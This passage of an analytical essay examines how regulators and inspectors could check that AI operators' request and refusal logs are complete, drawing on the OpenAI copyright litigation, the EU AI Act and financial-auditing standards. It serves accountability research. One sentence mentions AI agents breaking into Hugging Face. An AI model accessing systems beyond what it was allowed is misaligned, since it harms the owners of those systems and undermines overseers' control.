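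If OpenAI did replace conversations, the sample may no longer represent the list, because the missing conversations could differ from their replacements. Even a small number could matter, since relevant conversations were expected to be rare. The news organisations' highest estimate was about 1,200 relevant conversations in the whole sample, so 1,200 missing conversations could include as many relevant ones as the sample itself.

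Election auditors avoid this problem by counting a missing ballot as the worst possible one instead of drawing another. News Plaintiffs have similarly asked the court to find that the logs show "substantial and systematic" copying, or would have shown it if OpenAI had produced them properly, and to bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise. A court can impose such a penalty, which gives a company a strong reason to keep its records, but Giglietto had no such power over Facebook.

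Court proceedings are also slow. The news organisations first asked for the logs in May 2024, and Stein ruled 20 months later. The organisations count at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings over evidence before July 2026.

### What the law requires companies to log

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. As Zhao and colleagues explain, this requirement applies from December 2, 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. A general chat assistant would probably fall outside both groups unless somebody deployed it for a listed use.

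The system itself writes these logs. Ojewale and colleagues say the logs are meant to let regulators verify that a system operated as intended. But Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A regulator would still need a record from a second source to find requests that the logs omitted.

Other AI rules focus on training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews those based on the amount of computing power used. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. An American order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. Neither threshold creates any duty that applies when the finished model answers a request.

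Lawmakers could borrow a more precise standard from financial auditing. According to Zhao and colleagues, the international auditing standard ISA 315 distinguishes "occurrence", meaning that recorded events happened, from completeness, meaning that every event was recorded. A record of a refusal that never happened would fail the occurrence test, and a request missing from the records would fail the completeness test. A law could require an operator to pass both tests and to give an auditor the independent records needed to check.

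### Inspectors inside the company

Ojewale and colleagues report that outside auditors usually have only a limited view of a company's internal processes and logs, so researchers have called for continuous auditing from inside. An inspector with access to an AI operator's systems could examine the intake directly by reading the code that triggers log entries, sending test requests and following them through the servers, or installing her own counter in front of the filters.

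She could also compare records that the company keeps for other purposes, such as customers' bills, counts of network connections and logs of the work assigned to processors. These wouldn't match exactly, because one connection can carry several requests, but a large unexplained difference would be worth investigating. This kind of comparison exposed Facebook's error. An operator that wanted to hide 629 dropped requests would have to keep them out of every system she might check.

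With her own counter, she could test the log more exactly by comparing the operator's totals with her own counts for randomly chosen hours. If the log is missing entries in 5% of hours, checking 59 hours gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one such hour. The counter would have to run all the time, because otherwise the operator could log everything correctly only while it was on.

An inspector could also find out which filter and model handled a request, information hidden from relays and users. This might take considerable work. Ojewale and colleagues describe an imaginary bank that wants to know why its chatbot recommended an unsuitable mortgage. They say that in many real companies, the relevant details are scattered across configuration files, software logs and email threads.

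#### Dependence on the company

The copyright case also shows how much inspectors depend on the company they are inspecting. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. It proposed that the news organisations inspect the data themselves, on laptops it would provide in a single room in San Francisco. They travelled across the country repeatedly to do so. The news organisations now allege that OpenAI had been able to search the data all along, and say they learned this only by questioning its witness under oath a second time. If they are right, access to the data wasn't enough, because OpenAI had misled the inspectors about its own systems.

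The researchers who spent six days in OpenAI's offices after its agents broke into Hugging Face had even less power, since they could not compel anyone to testify.

A legal right of access doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Article 40 of the DSA lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms, but Trujillo and colleagues (2023) report that the European Commission preliminarily found that X had failed to provide it. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) still describes this route as unreliable. Ansari rated twenty ways of governing deployed AI systems and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. But that readiness depends on the company cooperating, and the adversaries Ansari considers include a company that lies about which model it runs.

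An inspector's counter, like a relay, would count only the requests that pass through it, so even a diligent inspector might see only part of the service.

#### Dependence on the inspectors

The public can't repeat an inspection the way anyone can repeat the count in an end-to-end verifiable election, so it has to trust the inspectors' competence and honesty, and often has to accept a report with parts removed. In the public copy of the news organisations' motion, much of the testimony that supposedly proves their case is blacked out. Ofcom may already have seen Grok's refusal records, but nobody outside the regulator and the company can tell.

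Some of this secrecy protects users. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on privacy in a way that monitoring a model's training does not. An inspector checking whether refusals were right has to read what people asked, but can't publish the conversations to prove her conclusions.

Elections reduce the need to trust any one observer by letting rival parties send their own. An AI operator could admit some inspectors chosen by a regulator and others chosen by its business customers, and let each group publish its disagreements. Winning over both groups would be harder than winning over one, but the operator would still control the building and the machines.
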